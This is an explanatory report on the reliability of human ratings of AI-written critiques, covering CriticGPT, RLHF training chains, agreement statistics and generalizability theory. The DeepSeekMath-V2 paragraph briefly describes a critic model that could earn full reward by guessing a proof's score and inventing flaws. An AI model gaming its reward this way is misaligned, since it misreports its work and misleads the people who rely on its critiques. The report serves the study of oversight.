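# How reliable are human judgments of the quality of AI-generated critiques?

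## What it means to rate a critique, and to rate it reliably

An AI-generated critique is a text in which a language model points out faults in an answer, an argument, a program or a scientific paper, often one written by another model. AI developers pay people to rate these critiques and use the ratings to train and evaluate critic models (models that write critiques). But ratings also vary for reasons unrelated to the critique, such as who rated it, which answer it was about, and when the rater saw it. The more ratings vary for these reasons, the less can be learned about a critique from its score.

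A short Python program is meant to open a file only if the file is in a folder called /safedir. It checks whether the file's full path begins with "/safedir", which is insecure because the path to a file in a neighbouring folder called /safedir_old begins the same way. One critique explains this bug correctly but also falsely claims that the Python function that computes the full path crashes when the file does not exist. Another critique misses the bug and makes two true but trivial points, about a long variable name and a needless comment. A rater has to decide which critique is better. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which describes how OpenAI trained its critic model CriticGPT, poses this choice in general terms and includes the program as an example.

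Careful raters can disagree about it. Some will not know the Python function well enough to notice the false claim, and others will not see how serious the path bug is. Raters who understand everything may still weigh a false alarm against a missed bug differently. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, wrote this trade-off down as a formula for the value of reporting a bug:

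P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

Here C_saved is the loss a true report spares the user, C_verification is the effort of checking the report, and C_false alarm is the damage if the report is wrong. If the path bug would expose private files and the false claim takes two minutes to refute, the critique that found the bug is clearly better. An engineer who reads fifty such comments a day may weigh false alarms much more heavily.

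McAleese and colleagues dealt with the problem by splitting the judgment up. Their raters used scales from 1 to 7 to record whether a critique pointed out a particular known bug, whether it missed other severe problems, whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem, and how concise it was. Raters then gave each critique an overall score relative to the others, so they still had to weigh these qualities themselves, but the separate scores at least show where the overall score comes from. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, scored critiques of philosophical and political arguments in a similar way. On scales from 0 to 1, four of them rated one critique of approval voting between 0.96 and 1.00 for the correctness of its claims but only between 0.27 and 0.35 overall. They gave it middling marks for how central its target was to the argument.

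### How ratings train a critic

The main reason to collect these ratings lies in how developers train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. As answers improve, the remaining mistakes become harder for people to spot, which is the reason OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives for building CriticGPT. A critic model that points at the suspicious line could help. To train one, developers apply the same method to the critiques:

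1. A model answers a question. For most of CriticGPT's training data, a rater then edited the model's code to insert a subtle bug and wrote a description of it. The inserted bug is a reference flaw, a fault known in advance against which a critique can be checked.
2. A critic model writes several critiques of that answer.
3. A rater scores or ranks them. In the CriticGPT work, the person who had inserted the bug compared three model-written critiques with a fourth made from their own description of the bug.
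4. Developers train a reward model, a separate model that reads a critique and predicts how raters would rank it.
5. Developers train the critic, by reinforcement learning, to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

Raters have no role after step 3. The critic learns only from the reward model's score, and the reward model learned only from the ratings, so no later step can separate a rater's mistakes from a rater's insights. If raters tend to favour long critiques because length looks like diligence, the reward model will score long critiques highly and the critic will write long ones. Errors without any pattern give the reward model contradictory examples, which makes what it learns less precise.

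CriticGPT's developers used the reward model again after training, to choose among critiques. For each answer, a search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques and picked one by its reward score plus an adjustable bonus for the number of passages it commented on. A fault in the reward model could therefore distort both the training and the final choice. The fault can then spread to other models, because critics are meant to help people rate answers. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new ones.

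Developers have since changed parts of this chain. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic of mathematical proofs, at first rewarding it for giving each proof the same score (0, 0.5 or 1) as a human expert. The critic could then earn full reward on a flawed proof by guessing the score and inventing the flaws. To prevent this, experts scored the critiques themselves, a second model learned to predict those scores, and the critic's reward was multiplied by the prediction. In the last two rounds of training, automated checks replaced human labels completely. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes reward models that write a critique before choosing between two answers, with human-written critiques for only a small fraction of the training data. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), citing the high cost and uncertain quality of human annotation,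 avoids rating critiques and instead rewards the critic when its critique leads to a better revised answer. Where developers do keep human judgments, fewer of them now guide more of the training, so a mistake in any one has a larger effect.

### The assumption that critiques are easier to judge

All this assumes that judging a critique is simpler than judging the answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) state this assumption openly in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They give the example that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding one, and compare this to the idea in complexity theory that checking a solution can take far less work than discovering it. Shao and colleagues say the same of proofs, and Cooper and colleagues extend the idea to philosophy, where people can often agree that an objection is good without agreeing on who is right.

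The assumption is most plausible for a specific claim that is true. Once a critique names /safedir_old, a programmer can confirm the bug in a minute. False claims can take longer, since the rater has to be sure that no reading makes them true, and McAleese and colleagues note that raters may struggle to check obscure ones. Completeness is even harder to judge, because the rater has to search the answer for severe problems the critique missed, which is the work the critique was supposed to spare them. Saunders and colleagues add that for some questions, judging a critique is no easier than judging the answer. For example, a critique of a plan to solve climate change may depend on economic forecasts that are as hard to judge as the plan.

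Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested a version of the assumption on 32 university graduates, using five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some participants answered a question directly. Others read two of these answers, wrote a critique and then gave their own answer. A third group worked from two answers and two critiques. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% to 91% across the three stages, and it also rose on the other four sets. People judging critiques took less time than people judging answers on four of the five sets.

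Part of the gain comes from the extra work that later participants could draw on. Wen and colleagues therefore also compared judging critiques with a majority vote among people who had judged only the answers, at roughly equal total effort. Judging critiques had an advantage of between zero and four percentage points, with each question worth 1.6 points. The experiment measured whether people reached the right answer, not whether they could score a critique accurately. It gives modest support for the assumption and provides little evidence about the 1-to-7 ratings that are used to train critics.

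### Reliability and validity

The usefulness of a set of ratings depends on its reliability and validity. Reliability is how much the ratings would stay the same if the developer had chosen different raters, tasks (the answers being critiqued) or occasions. Validity is how well the ratings measure what the developer cares about, which here is whether a critique is correct and useful.

Suppose a short critique names a real bug and a long, polished one describes a bug that does not exist. Three raters who mistake length for quality give the short critique 2, 2 and 2 out of 7, and the long one 6, 6 and 6. Their ratings are perfectly consistent but put the critiques in the wrong order. Three other raters check the code but use the scale erratically. They give the short critique 7, 3 and 5, and the long one 1, 4 and 4. One of them has the order wrong, and replacing any of them could change the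 averages noticeably, yet the averages of 5 and 3 put the better critique first. Ratings can therefore be valid on average even when each one is unreliable. But a developer who collects only one rating per critique cannot average out the errors.

Agreement among raters therefore cannot show that they are right. James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus* that oversimplified or biased instructions can produce high agreement, and that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the material. Whether a rating is valid also depends on how the critique will be used. Trębacz and colleagues argue that a checker used during training should catch as many errors as possible, even if it raises false alarms, while a checker that writes reviews for human programmers should avoid false alarms, even if it misses some errors.

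### Four ways to measure agreement

Studies of ratings usually report one of four statistics. Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance. Saunders and colleagues report agreement of around 75% on which of two critiques is better, but raters choosing at random would agree 50% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. With P_o as the observed agreement and P_e as the agreement expected by chance,

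κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_e comes from how often each rater uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. The correction matters most when nearly all verdicts are the same, as in this invented example of two raters and 100 critiques:

| | Rater B: good | Rater B: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: good** | 78 | 10 | 88 |
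| **Rater A: bad** | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| **Total** | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The raters agree on 78 + 2 = 80 critiques, so P_o is 0.80. If two people each said "good" at random 88% of the time, they would agree with probability 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.79. Kappa is then 0.01 / 0.21, about 0.05. If the 80 agreements had been 40 "good" and 40 "bad", with the same 20 disagreements, kappa would have been 0.60.

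Real data show the same effect. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. Agreement on whether a trial had randomised individuals or communities was 84%, but kappa was 0.04 because almost every trial had randomised individuals. Verdicts on whether a trial was of good quality were more evenly spread, with agreement of 87% and a kappa of 0.74. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of AI summaries of court rulings, reports exact agreement of 78.6% on one quality scale but a kappa of −0.11.

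Statisticians disagree about how to interpret this. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* objects that raters may say "good" most of the time because most items are good, which kappa doesn't take into account. Zec and colleagues recommend Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and comes to 0.75 for the table above. For training a critic, though, the low kappa is the more useful warning. Of the 22 critiques that at least one rater called bad, both raters called only 2 bad. A reward model has to learn the difference between good and bad critiques, and these ratings contain very little information about that difference. The safest practice is to publish the whole table.

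Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. It equals 1 − D_o / D_e, which compares how much the raters actually disagree (D_o) with how much they would disagree through chance alone (D_e). For the table it is 0.06, almost the same as kappa. Its advantages are that it works for any number of raters, allows missing ratings, and can count a 6 against a 7 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 7. This suits critique ratings, where a large pool of raters often overlaps on only some of the items.

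The intraclass correlation, which is meant for numerical scores, is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from raters or random error. It has several versions, which can give very different answers. If one rater scores three critiques 3, 5 and 7 and another scores them 1, 3 and 5, the two agree completely on the order of the critiques and the gaps between them. The version that measures consistency therefore gives 1, while the version that measures absolute agreement gives 0.67 because it counts the second rater's severity as error. Consistency is enough if each rater ranks critiques of the same answer side by side. If different people score different critiques and a developer compares the results, absolute agreement is the right version because the raters' severity affects the comparison.

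Each of these figures also depends on the critiques people rated, and AI critiques have changed a great deal. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found their model's critiques substantially less helpful than human ones. By 2024, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs. But CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code, and Trębacz and colleagues later called it unsuitable for practical deployment. The AI reviewer they described in December 2025 could read a whole code repository and run the program. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that authors and reviewers at a large AI conference preferred AI reviews to human ones on technical accuracy, though the AI still had trouble telling important issues from minor ones.

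Agreement figures from 2022 to 2024 therefore come from people rating much weaker critiques than those of 2026. They may not apply to the newer critiques, and it is hard to say whether they would be too high or too low. Better critiques contain fewer obvious mistakes for raters to agree on, and their remaining errors may take more expertise to detect. Raters also judge more of them "good", which can lower kappa even if the raters are as careful as before.

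## How a rating divides into critique quality, rater, task and occasion

A kappa or an intraclass correlation shows how much raters disagree, but not where the disagreement comes from. Suppose rater A gives a short critique 6 out of 7 and a long one 5, while rater B gives them 4 and 1. The overall mean is 4. Rater A's ratings average 5.5, which is 1.5 points above that mean, and the short critique's ratings average 5, which is 1 point above it. If only A's leniency and the critique's average mattered, A would give the short critique 4 + 1.5 + 1 = 6.5. A gave it 6, so these two effects leave −0.5 unexplained.

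Generalizability theory does this kind of accounting for whole sets of ratings. The older approach, classical test theory, treats a score as a true score plus a single error term (X = T + E), whereas generalizability theory has a separate error term for each source (X = T + E1 + E2 + …). Both formulas are from *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), teaching slides from NCME, a US measurement society. Cronbach, Gleser and Rajaratnam developed the idea in the early 1960s, and *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965) worked it out for two sources of variation at once. With Nanda, they published the first comprehensive treatment, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, in 1972. Brennan's short teaching module, *Generalizability Theory* (1992), still called that book the definitive one.

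The theory replaces the true score with a universe score, which Cronbach and colleagues defined as "something like the person's mean score over all acceptable observations" (quoted in Shavelson and Webb, 1981, *Generalizability Theory*). Here, the "person" is a critique or a critic model. A developer who has a rating from one rater on one day would usually have accepted a rating from another qualified rater on another day. The developer decides which raters and tasks are acceptable, and the universe score depends on that decision. In Brennan's example, one investigator accepts only college instructors with a doctorate in English as essay raters, while another is interested in high-school teachers. Similarly, a critic could have different universe scores among security engineers and general programmers.

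### The parts of one rating

Each critique belongs to one task, an arrangement that statisticians call nesting. Any rater could in principle score any critique on any occasion, which they call crossing. A rating is then the overall average plus eleven effects:

| Effect | What a high value means |
|---|---|
| Task | Critiques of this answer score well in general, perhaps because its bug is easy to explain |
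| Critique, within its task | This critique has a higher universe score than other critiques of the same answer |
| Rater | This rater scores everything generously (leniency) |
| Occasion | All raters score generously in this session |
| Task × rater | This rater is generous to every critique of this answer |
| Critique × rater | This rater likes this critique more than others do, beyond general leniency |
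| Task × occasion | All raters are generous to critiques of this answer in this session |
| Rater × occasion | This rater is more generous today than usual |
| Critique × occasion | All raters like this critique more in this session, perhaps because new guidelines favour its style |
| Task × rater × occasion | Today, this rater is generous to every critique of this answer |
| Critique × rater × occasion, plus everything else | This rater happened to score this critique high this time, perhaps by overlooking a false claim |

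The definitions make these effects uncorrelated. The variance of the ratings, which is their average squared distance from the mean, is therefore the sum of eleven variance components, one for each row. Each component measures how much its effect varies across the whole pool of raters, tasks and occasions. A large leniency component, for example, means that raters differ a lot in how generous they are.

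### Measuring a critique and comparing critics

Which components count as error depends on the question. When a rater ranks four critiques of one program, as in the CriticGPT work, the developer wants to measure each critique's quality (the critique effect). The task effect, which includes the program's difficulty, is the same for all four, so it doesn't change their ranking. The main sources of error are raters' individual tastes and momentary slips.

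A developer choosing which of two critic models to release needs to know which is better overall. One critic may be excellent on security bugs and poor on numerical code, while the other has the opposite strengths. If the evaluation happens to include many security bugs, the first critic will win, but it might lose on another sample of programs. This critic-by-task interaction is a real difference in quality between critiques, but it counts as error in the developer's overall comparison.

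Let s stand for critics, t for tasks and r for raters, and suppose each critic writes one critique per task. The differences between critiques of the same task then have two parts:

σ²(critique within task) = σ²(s) + σ²(st)

Here σ²(s) is the variance between critics' universe scores, and σ²(st) is the variance from critics doing better on some tasks than on others. Leaving occasions aside for now, the generalizability coefficient for comparing critics is

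σ²(s) / [σ²(s) + σ²(st)/n_t + σ²(sr)/n_r + σ²(str,e)/(n_t × n_r)]

The evaluation uses n_t tasks and n_r raters, and every rater scores every critic's critique on every task. The critic-by-rater component, σ²(sr), comes from raters who favour a particular critic across all tasks. The last component, σ²(str,e), combines a rater's liking for one particular critique with all remaining noise. Averaging the scores divides the critic-by-task component by n_t, σ²(sr) by n_r, and σ²(str,e) by n_t × n_r.

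Student testing has the same problem, with students in place of critics. Brennan (2000) shows in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* that when two raters score every student on one shared task, the student-by-task interaction counts as part of the target in the correlation between their scores. He argues that it almost always belongs in the error, because testers also want to know how students would do on other tasks. Likewise, raters can agree closely about individual critiques even when the ranking of critics would change on new tasks.

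To estimate the components, researchers run a generalizability study, ideally a fully crossed one. For each effect they compute a mean square, which measures how widely the relevant averages spread, and then subtract the spread that smaller effects would produce anyway. For the critic-by-rater component the calculation is

σ²(sr) = [MS(sr) − MS(str,e)] / n_t

They can then predict the reliability of an evaluation before running it by putting the estimates into the coefficient with other values of n_t and n_r. Brennan calls this second step a decision study.

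### A worked example

All the components in this example are invented. Let σ²(s) be 0.10, σ²(st) 0.30, σ²(sr) 0.05 and σ²(str,e) 0.90. With 100 tasks and 5 raters, the error is 0.30/100 + 0.05/5 + 0.90/500 = 0.0148, and the coefficient is 0.10/0.1148, or 0.87. Other designs give these results:

| Tasks | Raters | Ratings per critic | Error variance | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2500 | 0.07 |
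| 100 | 5 | 500 | 0.0148 | 0.87 |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 0.0110 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 25 | 2,500 | 0.0054 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 0.0042 | 0.96 |

Going from 100 to 500 tasks requires 2,000 more ratings per critic and raises the coefficient by only 0.03. Most of the remaining error is the critic-by-rater term, 0.05/5 = 0.01, which does not depend on the number of tasks. If one of the five raters dislikes a critic's blunt style, that dislike affects the rater's scores on every task, so adding tasks does not average it out. With five raters, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.10/0.11, or 0.91, however many tasks they rate. Adding raters has a limit too, since unlimited raters on a single task would give a coefficient of only 0.10/0.40, or 0.25.

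The ceiling can be low in practice. *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) applied a formula of this form to human ratings of emoji summaries by eight language models and found that three raters could not reach 0.8 with any number of sentences.

Classical test theory has no such ceiling. Its Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a longer test by dividing all the error by the same factor. In Brennan's invented essay example, three prompts and two raters give a coefficient of 0.74. The formula predicts 0.85 for six prompts, but the correct figure is 0.82, because doubling the prompts does not reduce the error from raters who favour particular students.

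The five-rater ceiling also depends on the same five people scoring every task. If five new people score each of the 100 tasks instead, each critic still receives 500 ratings, but individual tastes now average out over 500 people. The error falls to 0.30/100 + (0.05 + 0.90)/500 = 0.0049, and the coefficient rises to 0.95. However, such data merge σ²(sr) with σ²(str,e), as Brennan explains for essay raters, so a developer who collected only such data could not work out how reliable a fixed panel of five would be.

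### When the score itself matters

The generalizability coefficient suits questions about rank order. Like the consistency version of the intraclass correlation, it ignores a panel's overall strictness. The dependability coefficient corresponds to the absolute-agreement version. It suits comparisons between critics that different panels scored on different tasks, or a rule that a critic must average at least 5 out of 7 before release. It adds the panel's leniency and the difficulty of the tasks to the error:

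σ²(s) / [σ²(s) + σ²(t)/n_t + σ²(r)/n_r + σ²(st)/n_t + σ²(sr)/n_r + σ²(tr)/(n_t × n_r) + σ²(str,e)/(n_t × n_r)]

Suppose, again with invented values, that σ²(t) is 0.20, σ²(r) is 0.25 and σ²(tr) is 0.10. With 100 tasks and 5 raters, the dependability coefficient is 0.60, compared with 0.87 for rank order. Nearly all of the gap comes from differences in rater leniency, which add 0.25/5 = 0.05 to the error, more than three times the total rank-order error. With 50 raters, the dependability coefficient rises to 0.90. Five raters may therefore be enough to rank critics in one sitting but far too few to track a score from month to month.

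### What a side-by-side comparison cancels

Suppose one rater scores critiques a and b of the same program in the same session. Subtracting one rating from the other removes every effect that the two ratings share. The overall average drops out, and so do the task effect, the rater's leniency, the effect of the session and all the interactions among these three. Four of the eleven effects remain:

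difference = (critique a − critique b) + (rater's liking for a − rater's liking for b) + (session's effect on a − session's effect on b) + (leftover for a − leftover for b)

*Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) applies the same subtraction to one person's scores on two versions of a test. The subtraction removes the person's own effect and leaves only the differences between the versions and between the person's reactions to them.

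The main statistical argument for pairwise comparisons is that they cancel out differences in rater severity and task difficulty. A rater who never gives more than 4 and a rater who never gives less than 5 can still prefer the same critique, and neither has to decide how good critiques of a hard program should be. The benefit disappears if different people score the two critiques.

When one rater compares two critiques, the effect of individual taste, such as how heavily the rater weighs false alarms against missed bugs, does not cancel out. The effect of the occasion cancels only in part. A generous mood raises both ratings equally, but a rater who has just spent an hour refuting invented bugs may be harsher on a critique that contains a false claim, and might choose differently the next morning.

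With the invented components, critiques of the same task differ in universe score with variance 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40, while taste and noise add 0.05 + 0.90 = 0.95. If all the effects are normally distributed, one rater would choose the critique with the higher universe score in about 68% of random pairs, and two raters would make the same choice in about 60%. Leniency and task difficulty don't affect either figure, so the remaining error comes from taste and noise.

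Pairwise comparisons also lose information. One critique wins even if both are worthless. And because each comparison stays within one task, the data cannot show whether critiques of one answer are generally better than critiques of another.

### Taste and momentary noise

In the example that opened this section, rater A scored the short critique half a point lower than A's leniency and the critique's average predicted. Rater A may have a lasting dislike of terse critiques, or may have misread a line and would have given the critique a 7 an hour later. With one rating from each rater, both explanations fit the data equally well. Shavelson and Webb note that, in general, the interaction and the residual error form a single component when there is only one observation per combination.

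Adding more sources to the analysis does not solve this. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), which covers AI-generated scores, separates 31 effects for patients, models, prompt templates, formats and views, but it has only one observation per combination, so its highest-order interaction is still mixed with residual error. Only repeated ratings of the same critique by the same rater can separate the interaction from the error, since a lasting taste will show up again and a slip usually will not.

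The invented residual of 0.90 could hide two very different situations. In the table below, the last two columns give the expected correlation between two sets of ratings for critiques of the same task:

| Part of the 0.90 that is lasting taste | Part that is momentary noise | Same rater on two occasions | Two different raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.30 |

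An ordinary study with several raters and one rating from each would find a reliability of 0.30 whether most of the residual is taste or noise. Averaging in a second rating from the same person would raise reliability only to 0.31 if the residual is mostly taste, but to 0.42 if it is mostly noise. A second rating from a different person would raise it to 0.46 in either case, because it averages out both taste and noise.

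The 0.93 also shows why a rater's consistency is weak evidence about the critique. Brennan notes that correlating one rater's scores from two occasions counts that rater's personal taste as part of what the scores are meant to measure.

The occasion of rating can affect ordinary agreement figures even when nobody records it. Brennan shows that if all the raters work in one session, that session's effects on the ratings of particular critiques are counted as part of the critiques' quality. For example, raters who have just read new instructions to penalise nitpicks would agree closely about a nitpicking critique that afternoon, but might not by the next month. If each rater works in a different session, variation between sessions looks like disagreement between raters. Brennan adds that over longer periods, the raters often change along with the occasion, as do small details of the scoring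 rules or training, so the effect of time alone is hard to isolate.

### Where the theory stops

The formulas assume that the raters and tasks are random samples from the pools the developer cares about. Brennan concedes that this is seldom if ever literally true and defends it as "a useful idealization". Developers usually recruit raters through one or two companies and use tasks that are easy to obtain. If all the programs contain deliberately inserted bugs, the coefficient applies to other programs with inserted bugs but not to programs with naturally occurring bugs.

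Researchers also disagree about whether to treat raters as a sample. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) scored essays with two people and seven AI models, and treated all nine as a sample from a larger set of possible raters. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) treats AI judges as fixed, because people usually choose them deliberately. The choice can change the results. Sadab and Sakhawat found that 19 of 28 differences between systems were statistically significant when they treated their three human raters as the only ones that mattered, but none were when they treated the three as a sample of possible raters.

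Narrowing the universe raises the coefficient. In Brennan's essay example, it rises from 0.74 to 0.88 if the investigator cares only about the three prompts used, but the result then can't be generalized to other prompts. A developer could similarly raise a critic evaluation's coefficient by using only path-checking bugs, but would learn less about how the critics handle other code.

Small panels also make it hard to estimate the variance in leniency. With three raters, the estimate rests on three averages. Even if those averages contained no other noise and leniency were normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval would run from about a quarter of the estimate to about forty times it. With 50 raters, it would run from 0.7 to 1.6 times the estimate. Shavelson and Webb call the estimation of variance components the theory's Achilles heel, and add that the component for the thing being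 measured, here σ²(s), tends to be less stable than the error components because its estimate includes the uncertainty of all the others.

Variance estimates can even be negative, as happens for σ²(sr) whenever MS(str,e) exceeds MS(sr) by chance. Researchers commonly report these estimates as zero, since a true variance can't be negative. A zero from a small panel is therefore poor evidence that raters have no favourite critics, and an analyst who takes it literally will overestimate how much adding tasks improves reliability. In the worked example, replacing the true 0.05 with zero would raise the predicted coefficient for 500 tasks and 5 raters from 0.90 to 0.99.

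The model also adds effects together as if the rating scale had no limits. Suppose that, on a scale that ends at 7, a strict rater gives two critiques 4 and 6, and a lenient rater would score both 2 points higher. The lenient rater can give only 6 and 7, so the gap between the critiques shrinks from 2 points to 1. The analysis counts this change as a difference in taste, even though the raters differ only in leniency.

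Yes/no verdicts make this worse, because their variance depends on how often raters say yes. It is 0.25 when raters call half the critiques good and about 0.05 when they call 95% good. Variance components estimated on weak critiques may therefore not carry over to strong ones, as with kappa. The response format matters too. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* found that yes/no answers increased the share of variance that people had in common. Analysts can instead fit yes/no verdicts with a logit model, in which effects add up on the log-odds of a "yes". Messing tried this on AI models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Differences between questions remained the largest source of variance, at about 71%, but the share due to the wording of prompts rose from 2.7% to 6.1%.

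A single coefficient can also hide differences in how dependable scores are. In *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, Gui (2026) found that automated essay scores had a dependability of 0.88 for essays with the most predictable wording and 0.84 for those with the least predictable. The dependability of critique ratings could vary more than that, since some claims are much harder to check than others.

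The most serious gap is that the analysis cannot detect errors all raters share. A universe score is an average over acceptable raters, so if all of them overvalue length, the average does too. Suppose a shared preference for long critiques adds 0.10 to the variance between critics, unrelated to their real quality. The analysis would include this in σ²(s), which would double to 0.20, and the coefficient for 100 tasks and 5 raters would rise from 0.87 to 0.93. The ratings would look more reliable but be a worse guide to which critic is better, and adding more raters of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Detecting it requires evidence from outside the ratings, as Messing argues for AI judges. For critiques, reference flaws are one source of such evidence.

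## How often raters agree about critiques

Saunders and colleagues reported in 2022 that raters comparing AI-written critiques agreed around 75% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.5 after correcting for chance. Agreement was no higher than when raters compared the answers themselves. This counts against the assumption that critiques are easier to judge than answers, because easier judgments should produce more agreement.

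The critiques pointed out flaws in summaries of stories, encyclopedia entries and web articles. One AI summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and a helpful critique pointed out that the setting was a video game. OpenAI's contractors read a passage, an AI answer to each of several questions about it, and 8 to 16 AI critiques of each answer. They marked each critique as helpful or unhelpful, then ranked the helpful ones.

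Ranking only the helpful critiques probably lowered agreement. Raters easily agree that a useful critique is better than a useless one, but those pairs aren't counted when both raters have marked the useless critique as unhelpful. The summaries were also fairly easy to judge, taking contractors about ten minutes at most, so there was little room for critiques to be easier. The 75% figure therefore shows no advantage for critiques on a simple task, but critiques may or may not have an advantage when the task is to judge long programs or proofs.

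Saunders and colleagues also collected second opinions on whether critiques were valid. Some contractors wrote deliberately misleading summaries with a hidden flaw, and others critiqued them. The summary writers then judged the critiques. They accepted 73% of those written unaided and 71% of those written with AI suggestions, so they disagreed with the person who wrote the critique more than a quarter of the time. Real disagreement may have been higher, since the researchers assumed that any critique naming the hidden flaw was valid. But the judges were assessing criticism of their own writing, and may have resisted complaints about flaws they had not planned.

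### Two situations that both produce 75%

An agreement rate of 75% can mean very different things. Suppose that one critique in every pair really is better, and that each rater independently picks it 85% of the time. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745

If each rater independently picks the better critique 85% of the time, a majority of three picks it with probability 0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15, or about 94%. A majority of five is right 97% of the time. A developer can then improve accuracy by paying for more votes.

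Now suppose that half of the pairs are so clear that everyone picks the same critique, while on the other half raters might as well toss a coin. Two raters agree on all of the clear pairs and half of the others:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

Collecting more votes would not help here. One vote was enough for the clear pairs, and on the others a majority of three is as random as a single vote. If the developer hired a second panel of three, the two majorities would agree on 75% of pairs, the same rate as two individual raters. If raters were instead right 85% of the time, the two majorities would agree on 89%.

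When raters split about evenly between two critiques, the votes alone don't show why. The critiques may be equally good, in which case the right label is a tie, or they may differ in a way that no rater can detect, such as a false claim about an obscure function.

Adding a third rater does not reveal which situation the developer is in. Three votes on two options are either unanimous or split two to one, and a two-to-one split contains one agreeing pair out of three. The share of unanimous triples is therefore always 1.5 times the two-rater agreement minus 0.5, so it contains no new information. With four raters the situations begin to separate, and with ten they look completely different:

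| | Every rater right 85% of the time | Half clear pairs, half coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Three raters all agree | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| Four raters split two to two | 9.8% | 18.8% |
| Ten raters all agree | 19.7% | 50.1% |
| Ten raters split five to five | 0.8% | 12.3% |

Saunders and colleagues say they generally shared 5% of tasks among ten contractors to check the quality of the rankings. Ten votes on the same critiques would be enough to distinguish the two situations, which the 75% figure alone cannot do. Real ratings probably fall between the two, with some clear pairs, some where raters are guessing, and many where they are right more often than not.

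### A named bug and an overall preference

McAleese and colleagues measured agreement separately for different questions about a critique. Their raters were contractors who reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They saw four critiques of the same program side by side, without knowing who or what wrote each one. Most of the 1-to-7 scales had opposite answers at the two ends, with 4 meaning "I'm unsure". On the scale for the named bug, 1 meant that the critique had definitely missed it and 7 that it had definitely included it. These scores therefore measure how confident a rater is about a yes-or-no question. The overall score instead ran from the worst critique in the set to the best. Raters also explained their scores in writing, and more experienced reviewers checked a sample of the work, 14% of tasks for the median contractor.

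Raters agreed most on whether a critique had caught the bug named on the form. They agreed significantly less on the other questions, such as whether the critique contained nitpicks or missed severe problems. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially when the code was an ordinary low-rated ChatGPT answer.

The way McAleese and colleagues counted preferences may explain part of the low agreement. They derived each preference from the scores, so a 5 against a 4 counted as much as a 7 against a 1. They also broke ties at random, so raters agree only half the time on any pair of critiques that at least one of them scored equally. If 30% of pairs involve a tie and raters agree on 80% of the others, the measured agreement is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.71. Ties may be more common when no critique has found a serious problem, which would lower agreement on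 ordinary code in particular.

Agreement on overall preference improved significantly for programs with an inserted bug, where raters had a description of the bug. With the description, raters don't have to find the bug themselves, so fewer of them may reward a critique that missed it. The description can also suggest which fault matters most, so two raters who would otherwise disagree about whether a security hole is worse than a crash have a reason to focus on the same one.

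If the extra agreement comes from this shared focus, it is only partly good, because a critique that finds a different but equally real bug might be rated below one that repeats the description. CriticGPT shows some sign of a similar narrowing. McAleese and colleagues found that the model, which learned mostly from inserted bugs, came to omit many types of error that were rarer among them. The mix of training examples could explain this without any bias in the ratings.

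The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the description, because the programs were different. The inserted bugs were more severe on average than those contractors had caught in ordinary ChatGPT answers. Raters can easily tell a critique that catches a severe bug from one that misses it, even without a description. A cleaner test would use the same critiques of the same programs and show the description to only half of the raters.

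Low agreement may also have harmed training. Critics trained only on ratings of critiques of unmodified code did much worse in automated tests, on both inserted and naturally occurring bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that disagreement among raters produced a worse reward model. This is plausible, but many unmodified programs contain no severe bug, so the critics would have learned less from those ratings even if raters had agreed perfectly.

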